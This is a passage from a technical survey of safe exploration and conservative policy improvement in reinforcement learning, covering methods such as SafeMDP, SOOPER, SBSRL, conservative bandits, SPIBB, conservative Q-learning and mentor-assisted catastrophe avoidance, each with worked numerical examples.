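A state can also be safe now and still lead to disaster. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) separates the states that break no limit now from the *feasible set*, the states from which a given policy will never break one. The same car a hundred metres from the wall is in the feasible set of a policy that brakes, but not of one that keeps accelerating.

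### Exploring only where return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel objected to the ergodicity assumption and proposed a method that works without it. They imagine that someone may recall the learner at any moment, for example because it is a helicopter running low on fuel. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if, at a random recall time, some return policy would bring the learner home with probability at least δ. The learner looks for the δ-safe policy that explores most.

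Two simpler definitions of safety fail. The first labels each action as safe or unsafe, which ignores how often the learner takes it. An action with a 10% chance of leading to a dead end may be acceptable once but not repeatedly. The second requires only that a way back exists, but the learner may not know which way that is. Suppose a robot drops into a valley with two tunnels, only one of which leads out, and it can't turn round inside a tunnel. It has only a 50% chance of choosing the right one.

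Planning with an average of the possible worlds can completely hide the danger of getting stuck. Suppose the only way back is through a gate that is either unlocked or permanently locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each push opens the gate with probability one half, so a robot that keeps pushing eventually gets through. In reality, if the first push fails, the gate is locked and every later push will fail too.

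Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They plan with the averaged model but subtract a penalty for every uncertain move, so the calculated chance of return is never higher than the true one. In one of their examples, the way back is open with probability 80%. The averaged model lets the robot retry a blocked move, and each attempt incurs the penalty, so the calculated chance is 60%. A learner that requires more than 60% stays away, even though the real chance is higher.

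The learner first works out the best policy for returning from every state. It then plans the most informative exploration that keeps the chance of return high enough, takes one step, and plans again.

Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km map of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured by the fall in entropy.

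| Required chance of return | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Caution helped exploration here, although the rover that learned most was allowed a 30% chance of not getting home. A rover required to have a 98% chance of return in the averaged model, without the penalties, did as badly as the one with no requirement. All these results come from one stretch of terrain.

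### Certifying the way back

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends SafeOpt to a learner that must move through some states to reach others. Its method, SafeMDP, assumes that the learner knows where every action leads but not which states are safe. The learner may enter a new state only if SafeOpt's rule certifies it as safe and the learner can both reach it in one move from the current safe set and return to that set through certified states.

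States that meet the last condition are *returnable*. To find them, the learner starts with its current safe set and adds every certified state that has a move into it. It repeats this step with the enlarged set until there is nothing left to add.

Suppose a rover at A can drop onto a ledge B, whose only exit leads back to A through a hollow C. The safety limit is 0, L is 1, and B and C are at distances 1 and 2 from A. If the rover knows only that A scores at least 1.5, it can certify B but not C. It must stay off the ledge, because the way back might be unsafe. If further measurements at A show a score of at least 2.1, the rover can also certify C and enter B.

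Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything that the learner can safely reach and leave, up to a chosen measurement error. The proof needs the same constants as SafeOpt's, L and the norm bound B.

In a test on a smaller area of Mars, 120 by 70 metres and beside a crater, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds of measurement. Without the check for a way back, the rover quickly reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety limit, it crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. A version that didn't seek out measurements likely to enlarge the safe set stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

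These experiments used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires. Turchetta and colleagues aimed for safety in each round rather than over the whole run, and they note that Moldovan and Abbeel did the same. Small risks can therefore accumulate across rounds in both sets of experiments.

SafeMDP also assumes that an action always has the same result, whereas a real rover may slip. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the check for a way back so that it covers uncertain moves. It looks for return paths that would still work if one move went wrong.

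### Learning which actions can be undone

A learner that doesn't know where its actions lead can try to estimate from experience whether it can undo them. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) train a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. If a robot keeps opening and closing a door, "open" is as likely to come before "closed" as after it, but if it breaks a vase, "whole" always comes before "broken". When the network can predict the order with confidence, the change from the first observation to the second is probably irreversible.

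A policy's chance of returning to a state after an action is provably at most twice the probability that this state comes second when paired with the state the action led to. For example, if "whole" follows "broken" in only 1% of such pairs, the policy undoes the damage at most 2% of the time.

This bound applies to the policy that produced the data, and a better policy might be able to undo the action. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, for example, one particular push takes at least 17 moves to undo. If a policy picks among four actions with equal probability, the theory guarantees only that the estimated reversibility of that push is at least about 3 in 100 billion. In practice, the network's estimates for Sokoban were close to the true values.

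The learner can penalize steps that look irreversible, which still permits them when the reward is large enough. With this penalty, a standard learning method learned to solve all 1,000 Sokoban levels in the test and clearly outperformed the same method without it. The learner can also reject any action whose estimated reversibility is too low and draw a new one. In pole balancing, this filter kept the pole up in extremely long runs, even though the underlying policy chose actions at random. The best conventionally trained learner in the comparison lasted 2,801 steps.

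The filter also worked in a grid world where stepping on grass spoils it permanently. A learner with the filter reached its goal without damaging any grass during training, though it learned more slowly than one without it. But the filter's network had first learned from the runs of a random policy that could step on the grass. On a physical machine, someone would have to supply records of irreversible mistakes or let the learner make some.

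The threshold for rejecting actions is also hard to set. If the threshold is too low, the filter lets some irreversible actions through, and if it is too high, the filter can stop the learner from doing its task. Reversibility is only a rough guide to harm, because an irreversible action, such as delivering a parcel, may be harmless.

### Giving the learner a budget for harm

A *constrained MDP* measures harm directly as a cost and limits it in the same way as CPO. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget. CPO can exceed that budget while it is learning, but safe exploration requires every policy the learner runs, including the first, to stay within it.

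*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* presents a method for this called SOOPER. It starts with a conservative policy that already meets the budget. Engineers can train this policy in a simulator or on recorded data. While acting, SOOPER learns a model of how the machine responds. In the experiments, the model consists of several neural networks trained on the same data, and their disagreement indicates how uncertain the model is.

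SOOPER also trains a more ambitious policy. Before taking an action this policy proposes, SOOPER adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and then following the conservative policy. The forecast includes a penalty of λ times the model's uncertainty along the way. If the sum is below the budget, SOOPER takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the conservative policy.

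Suppose the budget is 10 and the learner has already incurred a cost of 4. The model predicts a further cost of 3, with a total uncertainty of 2. With λ = 1, the sum is 4 + 3 + (1 × 2) = 9, which is within the budget, so the learner takes the action. With λ = 2, the sum is 4 + 3 + (2 × 2) = 11, so the learner switches to the conservative policy.

This rule protects the budget because the learner follows its own plan only when it could switch to the conservative policy immediately afterwards and still expect to stay within the limit. The conservative policy serves the same purpose as the route back in SafeMDP. However, the formal guarantee discounts later harm. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% as much as one at the start.

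### How SOOPER plans

The ambitious policy trains inside the learned model, where a crash does no damage. Each simulated run ends at the point where SOOPER would switch to the conservative policy in reality. The learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the conservative policy would earn from there. If that estimate is 20 and the learner finds a route within the budget that earns 35, it gains 15 by avoiding the switch.

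SOOPER adds a bonus for visiting places where its model is uncertain. Some of these places offer little reward, but data from them reduce the uncertainty penalty in the cost forecast, so the learner can then try policies that the check previously blocked. Many earlier methods first enlarged the safe set without regard to reward and only then looked for a good policy, so they could perform badly for a long time.

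The paper proves that, with high probability, every episode meets the budget in expectation and regret over N episodes is at most proportional to Γ^(7/2) × √N, where Γ measures how much the learner can discover about the machine in that time. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks to zero if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N, as it does when the machine's responses are very smooth.

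These results assume that the conservative policy is safe, that the noise is normally distributed, and that someone knows suitable Lipschitz constants and a norm bound. They also require a model with reliable uncertainty estimates, which neural networks do not guarantee.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The researchers first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the conservative policy had trained under the wrong physics, for example with a pole of a different length. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five, and it matched or beat every other method that did so. In most of these experiments, the cost was an average over 128 runs, so an individual run could still exceed the budget.

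SOOPER was then tested, with five random seeds, on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost depended on how hard the car hit a tyre and whether it left the arena. Starting from a policy trained in a simple simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward while meeting the cost limit throughout learning. It also stayed within the limit when its conservative policy came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving.

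Ending the simulated runs at the switch gave the learner a signal that its plans were triggering the conservative policy, and SOOPER switched less often as training went on. Without that signal, the learner continued to incur high costs.

The conservative policy also helped the learner find good behaviour. In one test, the learner had to reach a goal half the usual size. A fallback that only braked kept the learner within its budget, but the learner improved more slowly than with a conservative policy that had practised on the larger goal. Learners that trained their ambitious policy from scratch did not master the task within 200 episodes.

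In a simulated task of swinging up a pole, SOOPER met the limit more reliably when it was more pessimistic. Raising λ, which controls the pessimism, reduced rewards only slightly. An intermediate bonus for exploring worked best. The learner failed to enlarge its range of safe policies when the bonus was too small, and spent too much time gathering information when it was too large. The size of the bonus mattered less over more episodes.

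### Checking a policy in several possible worlds

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents SBSRL, a method that handles uncertainty differently. It draws several models of the machine that are consistent with the data, and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is within the budget in every model. Suppose the budget is 10 and five models predict costs of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 12. The average is 8, but SBSRL rejects the policy because one model predicts 12. SBSRL checks the policy before each episode, whereas SOOPER can switch policies partway through.

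SBSRL also explores without a bonus, by requiring each policy to visit states uncertain enough to provide a minimum amount of information. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets this requirement, the learner uses it. When no safe policy can meet the requirement, the learner stops exploring, since it can already predict the effects of its remaining safe options well.

Vignola and colleagues prove that when SBSRL uses Gaussian-process models, every episode meets the budget in expectation, with high probability, and the final policy is close to the best reachable one. A policy is reachable only if a continuous path of safe policies connects it to one known to be safe at the start, so SBSRL, like SafeOpt, can't reach safe policies that are cut off from the starting ones by unsafe policies.

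The proof can require a very large number of models. For a machine whose state consists of four numbers, with a norm bound of 2 and a 1% allowed chance of failing to draw a sufficiently accurate model, the formula gives at least 14,000 models. The Gaussian-process experiments used 30, which was enough to stay within the budget in simulated pendulum and cart-and-pole tasks. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the budget in both tasks.

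For more complicated machines, Vignola and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with five neural networks, a version they say their theorems don't cover. They tested it on a race car over 75 episodes, starting from 25,000 recorded steps of safe but mediocre driving. The car improved and stayed within a safety limit that allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that averaged the networks' predictions did worse on the same safety measure. In a simulated task, using more than five networks left a wider safety margin but slightly reduced performance, much as raising λ does in SOOPER.

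They also compared SBSRL with SOOPER on simulated tasks, starting both from the same recorded data. SBSRL stayed within the budget throughout and earned more reward than the other methods that were safe. The recorded data could come from an unsafe policy, so collecting it may have involved risks even if the later learning was safe.

### Safety at every step with less computation

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, return to the problem of a rover that must be safe at every step. Their method, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps SafeMDP's conditions for entering a state but replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, while updating the average takes the same short time regardless of how many measurements there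 are.

The average has an error that more data can't remove, because it includes measurements from neighbouring squares. If it covers a radius of λ (a distance here, unrelated to SOOPER's penalty), the error can be as large as L × λ even without noise. In their Mars test, Murali and colleagues set L to 0.08 and λ to 1, so the formula gives a possible error of about 0.15 after ten nearby measurements and 0.10 after a hundred, and it never falls below 0.08.

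This error also limits the guarantee on the final policy. With γ = 0.99, the guarantee always allows a shortfall of more than 16 points from the best safe policy, on a scale where earning 1 at every step is worth 100.

The Mars test used a 40 × 40 grid on which slopes steeper than 29 degrees were unsafe. The paper reports that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 states as safe, while SNO-MDP, a Gaussian-process method, certified 674. This comparison is unreliable because the grid has only 1,600 squares, about a sixth of them unsafe, and so can't contain 1,979 different safe squares. SNO-MDP also used a rule that stops enlarging the safe set early, which may explain part of any real difference.

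The other results also favoured CoLSafe-MDP. It finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time and made no unsafe moves, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and made one. Its final policy earned an average reward of 0.98, against 0.57 for SNO-MDP. However, Murali and colleagues generated the rewards at random and reused the value of L from an artificial grid, so the safety guarantee holds on Mars only if that value is right for the terrain. They also acknowledge that CoLSafe-MDP needs more steps to enlarge its safe set. For a rover, the extra steps could outweigh the saved computing time if driving is slower or riskier than computing.

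### What each method has to assume

For each method, the table lists what someone must provide before learning starts and what the method protects. All the guarantees hold only with high probability.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Resets | What the guarantee covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| δ-safe exploration | Probabilities for where each action leads | No | The chance of getting home, assessed at each planning step |
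| SafeMDP | Where each action leads, a safe starting set, L and B | No | Safety at every step |
| Learned reversibility | Recorded runs, or time to learn from new ones | Yes, in the experiments | No guarantee of safety |
| SOOPER | A safe conservative policy, Lipschitz constants and B | Yes | Expected total cost in each episode |
| SBSRL | A rough model with a known error bound, and a policy that is safe under it | Yes | Expected total cost in each episode |
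| CoLSafe-MDP | Where each action leads, a safe starting set and L | No | Safety at every step |

SafeMDP and CoLSafe-MDP can keep every step safe without resets because they work on a finite map where the learner already knows the result of each move. SOOPER and SBSRL can learn how an unfamiliar machine responds, but someone has to return it to a starting position after each episode.

A budget for expected cost can also permit a rare disaster. Suppose the budget is 15 and a policy has a 1% chance of a crash that costs 1,000, with no other costs. Its expected cost is 10, so either method could allow the policy. Both papers leave learning without resets and limiting the danger in individual states for future work.

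## How can a learner improve on a policy in use without falling below it?

SOOPER and SBSRL limit a separate score for harm. Businesses often have a simpler worry, that a learner will earn less than the policy it replaces. An existing policy whose performance is known or trusted is called a *baseline policy*. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical company that earns its revenue from clicks on its website and must never fall more than 10% behind its usual revenue. Another version of the page might earn more, but the company can find out only by showing it to visitors.

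### Saving up for a trial

In each round, the learner chooses either a default option or one of K alternatives. After every round t, the total expected reward of its choices so far must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t, where μ₀ is the default's average reward per round and α is the fraction of that reward the company is willing to lose. The learner's *budget* is the amount by which its total exceeds this minimum.

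Suppose α is 0.1 and the default is worth 0.5 a round, so the limit rises by 0.45 each round. A default round adds 0.05 to the budget. Trying a worthless option reduces the budget by 0.45, so it takes nine default rounds to build up enough for one such trial. An option worth 0.4 reduces the budget by only 0.05, and one worth 0.6 adds 0.15, which allows more exploration.

The simplest method, BudgetFirst, plays the default until the budget is at least as large as the worst regret an ordinary bandit method could have over the whole period, then switches to that method. With K = 4 alternatives and n = 10,000 rounds, that regret is about √(Kn), or 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each default round adds 0.05 to the budget, so reaching 200 takes 4,000 rounds. If the best option earns 0.6 per round, 0.1 more than the default, playing the default for those rounds earns 400 less than playing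 the best option would.

In each round, Conservative UCB finds the option with the highest plausible reward, as the standard UCB (upper confidence bound) method does. It then calculates what the budget would be after trying that option, valuing every alternative at the lower end of its confidence interval. If the result is at least zero, it tries the option. Otherwise it plays the default, which adds to the budget.

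### The price of the limit

Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, Conservative UCB always stays within the limit, and that its regret exceeds the usual bound for UCB by an amount of order K/(αμ₀), up to a logarithmic factor. In the example, K/(αμ₀) is still 80 at a million rounds, while BudgetFirst's loss during the saving phase grows from 400 to 4,000.

They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Any method that respects the limit has, for some set of rewards, a regret of at least K/(51αμ₀) or √(Kn)/7.2, whichever is larger. The first expression has the same form as Conservative UCB's extra regret but a much smaller constant. In the example, the first is 1.6 and the second is 28. The first is larger only if α is below about 0.6%, so the theorem doesn't show that a 10% limit must add much regret.

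The lower bound holds even if the learner has to meet the limit only in the last round. In simulations, the default was worth 0.5, one alternative 0.6 and three others 0.4. A method that had to meet the limit only in the last round still did very well there, because it could break the limit early on while it explored. Conservative UCB did worse as α approached zero, but with α = 0.1 its long-run average regret came close to that of ordinary UCB. Having to learn the default's value made little difference.

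BudgetFirst saves a far larger budget than it needs. *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the required budget need not grow with the number of rounds, because a learner that finds a better option starts to rebuild its budget. Let Δ be the best option's advantage over the default. After m rounds of exploration, the learner has used at most about √(Km) − (Δ + αμ₀)m of its budget. With Δ = 0.1, this peaks at 6.7 after 44 rounds, so about 133 default rounds are enough instead of 4,000. With this smaller budget, the two-stage method is also optimal in the worst case, but the learner has to know Δ in advance.

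All these methods need a limit on how much a single trial can lose. Wu and colleagues assume that average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no trial in the example reduces the budget by more than 0.45. If a trial could reduce it by 1,000, the learner would need about 20,000 default rounds to cover the loss, and no budget would be large enough if losses had no limit.

Their guarantee also concerns expected rewards, so bad luck can still push actual revenue below the limit. In *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, Du, Wang and Huang (2021) protect the reward actually received. Their learner explores only if it would still meet the limit after a reward of zero. The protection is certain provided rewards are never negative and the default's reward is constant or stays within a known range.

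### Less cautious versions

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of Conservative UCB that was given its true budget. This version had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB, while the standard version, which has to estimate its budget, had much more. Most of the extra regret here therefore came from loose budget estimates, not from the conservative constraint itself.

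In the earlier example, with the tighter of Wu and colleagues' two formulas for confidence intervals and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, an option worth 0.4 needs about 110 trials before its lower bound rises above zero. Until then, the learner deducts 0.45 for each trial, although the correct deduction is 0.05. It therefore needs about 1,000 default rounds to offset these trials, when about 110 would be enough.

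Garcelon and colleagues reduce the problem by using the total reward received so far instead of a separate pessimistic estimate for each past choice. If the most promising option is too risky, their learner picks the most promising one that is safe enough, and uses the default only if there is none. They also consider a manager who checks the total only every few days, which leaves the learner more freedom between checks.

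It is also harder to confirm an improvement when the baseline's own performance is uncertain. Suppose an old web page earns about 0.5, give or take 0.2 because nobody knows this season's demand, and a new page would earn exactly 0.1 more whatever the demand. Comparing the new page's lower bound of 0.4 with the old page's upper bound of 0.7 suggests that the new page might be 0.3 worse. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, avoids counting the shared error twice by bounding the difference directly. With this method, the learner in Cheng's experiments returned to the baseline much less often.

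*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) measures how much a conservative constraint increases regret when a learner shows two items at a time and sees only which one people prefer. In one experiment, the conservative learner had 1.39 times the regret of the unconstrained learner, and always using the baseline led to 3.5 times the conservative learner's regret. In another, the unconstrained learner began at 86% of the baseline's total and stayed below the constraint's minimum for about 190 rounds. The conservative learner never fell below 101%, but it had 2.69 times the unconstrained learner's regret. The constraint counts only the better of the two items shown, so the other could be much worse than the baseline.

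A learner that always follows a single default option learns nothing about the alternatives. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) considers a baseline that picks each option some of the time, so following it also provides useful data. The paper allows the learner's expected loss relative to that baseline to grow only logarithmically with time.

A stricter rule in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every round to reach at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's expected reward. Extra reward from earlier rounds can't make up for a shortfall, so with the same numbers the learner may try only options whose expected reward is at least 0.45. It can still learn about the others because rewards in this model depend on shared parameters, so trying one option also gives information about the rest.

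### When the baseline starts from a worse position

In an MDP, returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget. Suppose a shop's baseline ordering policy earns 0.5 a month, and an experiment leaves the shelves empty. The shop then earns nothing for two months while it restocks, so the budget falls by 0.9 even though the learner is following the baseline again.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares the learner with a baseline that has run from the beginning, through its own sequence of states. Before trying a new policy, the paper's method, CUCRL2, estimates the policy's reward in the worst model consistent with the data. It also allows for an unfavourable starting state and for the longest time the policy might run before the next check. If the total could fall below the limit, CUCRL2 runs the baseline instead.

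Regret provably still grows in proportion to √T over T steps, as it does for the same method without the limit. However, the learner may have to follow the baseline for about √T steps, whereas Conservative UCB needs a number of baseline steps that grows only logarithmically. The proof also assumes a strict form of ergodicity, in which every policy eventually reaches every state, so it doesn't cover traps. Whether a weaker assumption would be enough is an open question.

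Resets make the problem much easier. If every episode has a fixed length and starts in the same state, the budget works as it does in a bandit, and the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated warehouse that could hold six items. The baseline's average reward was 0.565 per step, and the best policy's was 0.603. CUCRL2 met the limit throughout, while the unconstrained method broke it for a significant part of the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

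A limit on the running total can still allow serious harm in one episode. A clinic that has treated many patients well could use its accumulated budget to try a risky experiment on the next one. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) applies the limit to each episode instead. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* gives each episode its own exploration budget and tests this on sepsis and HIV treatment tasks, where each patient is one episode.

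### Testing a new policy on old records

In *offline reinforcement learning*, a learner avoids risky trials by studying only records of the baseline's past decisions. Training this way is safe, but the new policy may still perform worse than the baseline in use.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) estimates a new policy's performance by importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy is more likely to produce than the old one. If the old policy took an action with probability 0.5 and the new one would take it with probability 0.9, that step multiplies the run's weight by 1.8. Ten such steps give a weight of 357, and twenty give about 127,000, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

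Their method uses a fifth of the runs to choose one candidate policy and the rest to test it. It recommends the candidate only if a lower confidence bound on its performance reaches a level the user has set, such as the baseline's performance. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Testing many candidates on the same data would make it more likely that a bad one passed. If 20 bad policies each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

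On a standard simulated task in which a car has to climb out of a valley, the strictest version of the test could approve an improvement after 900 runs. A version that resamples the data needed as few as 50, but its guarantee is only approximate. With a permitted error rate of 5%, fewer than 0.6% of approvals were wrong on this task, and none were wrong on a small grid world or in a simulation built from a company's marketing data. On the grid world, conservative policy iteration would have needed more than 1,400 runs to make a single change.

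Repeating the procedure can increase the risk of approving a bad policy. The original paper put the chance of at least one bad approval at no more than 2δ, where δ is the error rate permitted each time. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrects this to kδ for k repetitions. With δ = 5%, the bound is 50% after ten repetitions and reaches 100% after 20, when it no longer limits the risk. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a similar test repeatedly, with each approved driving policy becoming the standard for the next. It uses a lower bound for the candidate but an ordinary estimate for the current policy, and that estimate could be too low.

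### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) lets the learner change only the decisions for which it has enough data. The method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. SPIBB gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold. The table shows the paper's example for one state.

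| Action | Estimated value | Enough data? | Baseline probability | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | No | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 4 | No | 20% | 20% |

Action 4 looks best, but its estimate may rest on one or two lucky results, so SPIBB doesn't make it more likely.

Laroche and colleagues compared several methods on 100,000 randomly generated datasets from a 5 × 5 grid. The baseline scored 0.4, and the best possible policy 0.6. Ordinary learning from the data improved on the baseline on average, but it relied on actions recorded only once or twice. As a result, its worst 1% of policies did very badly, sometimes even with large datasets. A variant of SPIBB that can lower the probability of a rarely recorded action, but never raise it, stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1%, though this variant has no formal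 guarantee.

The original version of SPIBB has a safety guarantee, but it is uninformative at the thresholds used in practice. With a threshold of 20 records and a 5% chance of error, the theorem limits the loss on this grid only to about 128 minus the predicted improvement, although no policy can score above 1. Reducing the 128 to 0.1 would require about 33 million records of every action the learner wanted to change, in every state. The evidence that SPIBB is safe with small datasets is therefore experimental.

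SPIBB also worked in a simulated helicopter task with a neural network, where ordinary deep Q-learning did much worse than the baseline. It was less useful when the baseline was poor, because almost any change was then an improvement and SPIBB was too cautious with small datasets.

The method requires the baseline's action probabilities, which old records may not include. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds when the baseline is estimated from the records. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual limit on changes and reports better safety and average performance.

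### Lowering the value of unsupported actions

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) changes the learner's estimates instead of directly restricting its policy. A *Q-value* is the total reward a learner expects after taking an action in a given state. A learner that picks the action with the highest Q-value tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. During live learning, it would try the action and correct the estimate, but with only recorded data it cannot, and it uses the inflated value to estimate the values of earlier actions too.

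Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty that lowers the Q-values of actions the new policy favours and raises those of actions common in the data. For a single decision with no later consequences, it lowers each estimate by

w × (probability under the new policy ÷ probability in the data − 1),

where w is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the data contain action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the new policy would reverse these shares. With w = 0.1, B's estimate falls by 0.8 and A's rises by about 0.09. The new policy's estimated value falls by about 0.71, so B must look much better than A to justify the change. A policy that matches the data has no penalty.

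Kumar and colleagues prove that if w is large enough, the policy's estimated value will, with high probability, be no higher than its true value. The necessary w shrinks as the data grow. The estimate for a single action can still be too high, as A's may be here. In their experiments, CQL often obtained two to five times as much reward as earlier offline methods.

The penalty can also hold a policy close to bad behaviour. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed records of expert and random behaviour for two simulated robots, and found that CQL did worse as the share of random behaviour rose. The penalty depends on how common an action is in the data, and adding random behaviour makes the expert's actions less common.

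### Good actions missing from the data

CQL is an example of *pessimism*, which treats an uncertain option as if it were as bad as the evidence allows. Suppose a learner has a valid lower bound on the value of every policy and picks the policy with the highest bound. If the baseline has a value of 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.48, the chosen policy's bound is at least 0.48, so it can be at most 0.02 worse than the baseline. This protection is strong when the baseline collected the data, because its value is then the easiest to estimate, and weaker when the baseline is poorly estimated.

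A learner cannot discover the value of an untried action by being pessimistic. If the baseline never takes action X, its records are the same whether X is good or bad, as in the Heaven or Hell problem. The learner can judge X only by assuming that it resembles a recorded action. Importance sampling leaves any reward a policy would get through X out of its estimate. SPIBB leaves X's probability at zero, and CQL's guarantee covers only policies that stick to recorded actions.

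More records from the same baseline wouldn't help, since none of them would include X, so somebody has to try it. If the baseline earns 0.5 a round and the company can accept total earnings 10% below the baseline's, a conservative bandit could try X once after nine rounds of the baseline, provided X can't earn less than zero.

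## Can a learner avoid risky trials by asking for help or declining to act?

If trying an action could destroy the machine, no amount of past reward can make up for the loss. The learner can still ask someone who knows what the action does, or decline to take it.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner whose only aim is to avoid irreparable harm. In each round, the learner sees a situation and either picks an action or asks a mentor. The payoff is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of getting through every round without a catastrophe.

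Ordinary regret adds the payoffs instead, so it can be tiny per round even when disaster is almost certain. Suppose that over a million rounds a learner takes 1,000 actions that each carry a 1% risk of disaster, and is otherwise safe. It loses only 0.00001 per round on average, but its chance of surviving is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's chance of surviving all the rounds minus the learner's. They require this difference to shrink to zero as the number of rounds T grows. The number of questions must also grow more slowly than T, so that the learner gradually becomes self-sufficient.

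The learner never sees the payoffs, because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. To use an answer in a different situation, the learner assumes *local generalisation*, which means that if it copies what the mentor did in a situation at distance d, its chance of surviving the round is at most L × d lower than if it asked again. With L = 0.5, advice from a distance of 0.02 adds at most one percentage point of risk.

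### When a few questions are enough

Local generalisation alone does not make it safe for a learner to ask for help only rarely. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run if the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than the number of time steps, even if its mentor never would cause one.

In this construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. An opponent divides the range into f equal sections and tosses a coin for each one to decide which action is safe there. The other action's risk rises from zero at the section's edges to L/(2f) at its centre, the most that local generalisation allows. The learner can't use an answer from one section to infer which action is safe in another.

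With L = 1, a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never get a question. The learner has to guess in those sections, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, each time at an average risk of one in 40,000. Its chance of surviving is about one in 77,000. More questions would help, but the opponent can respond with more sections as long as the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

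The learner fails because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern. Plaut and colleagues' positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes for an obstacle at 20 metres but not for one at 10. In the coin-toss construction, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it has no limit.

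A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are somewhat random, so that no small set of them is too likely. If an opponent can choose each situation exactly, the theorem requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is a stricter condition. Even for the braking rules, this dimension is infinite.

Under either condition, the learner keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently. In the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights. It takes the action that policy proposes if it has a record of the mentor taking the same action in a similar enough situation. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

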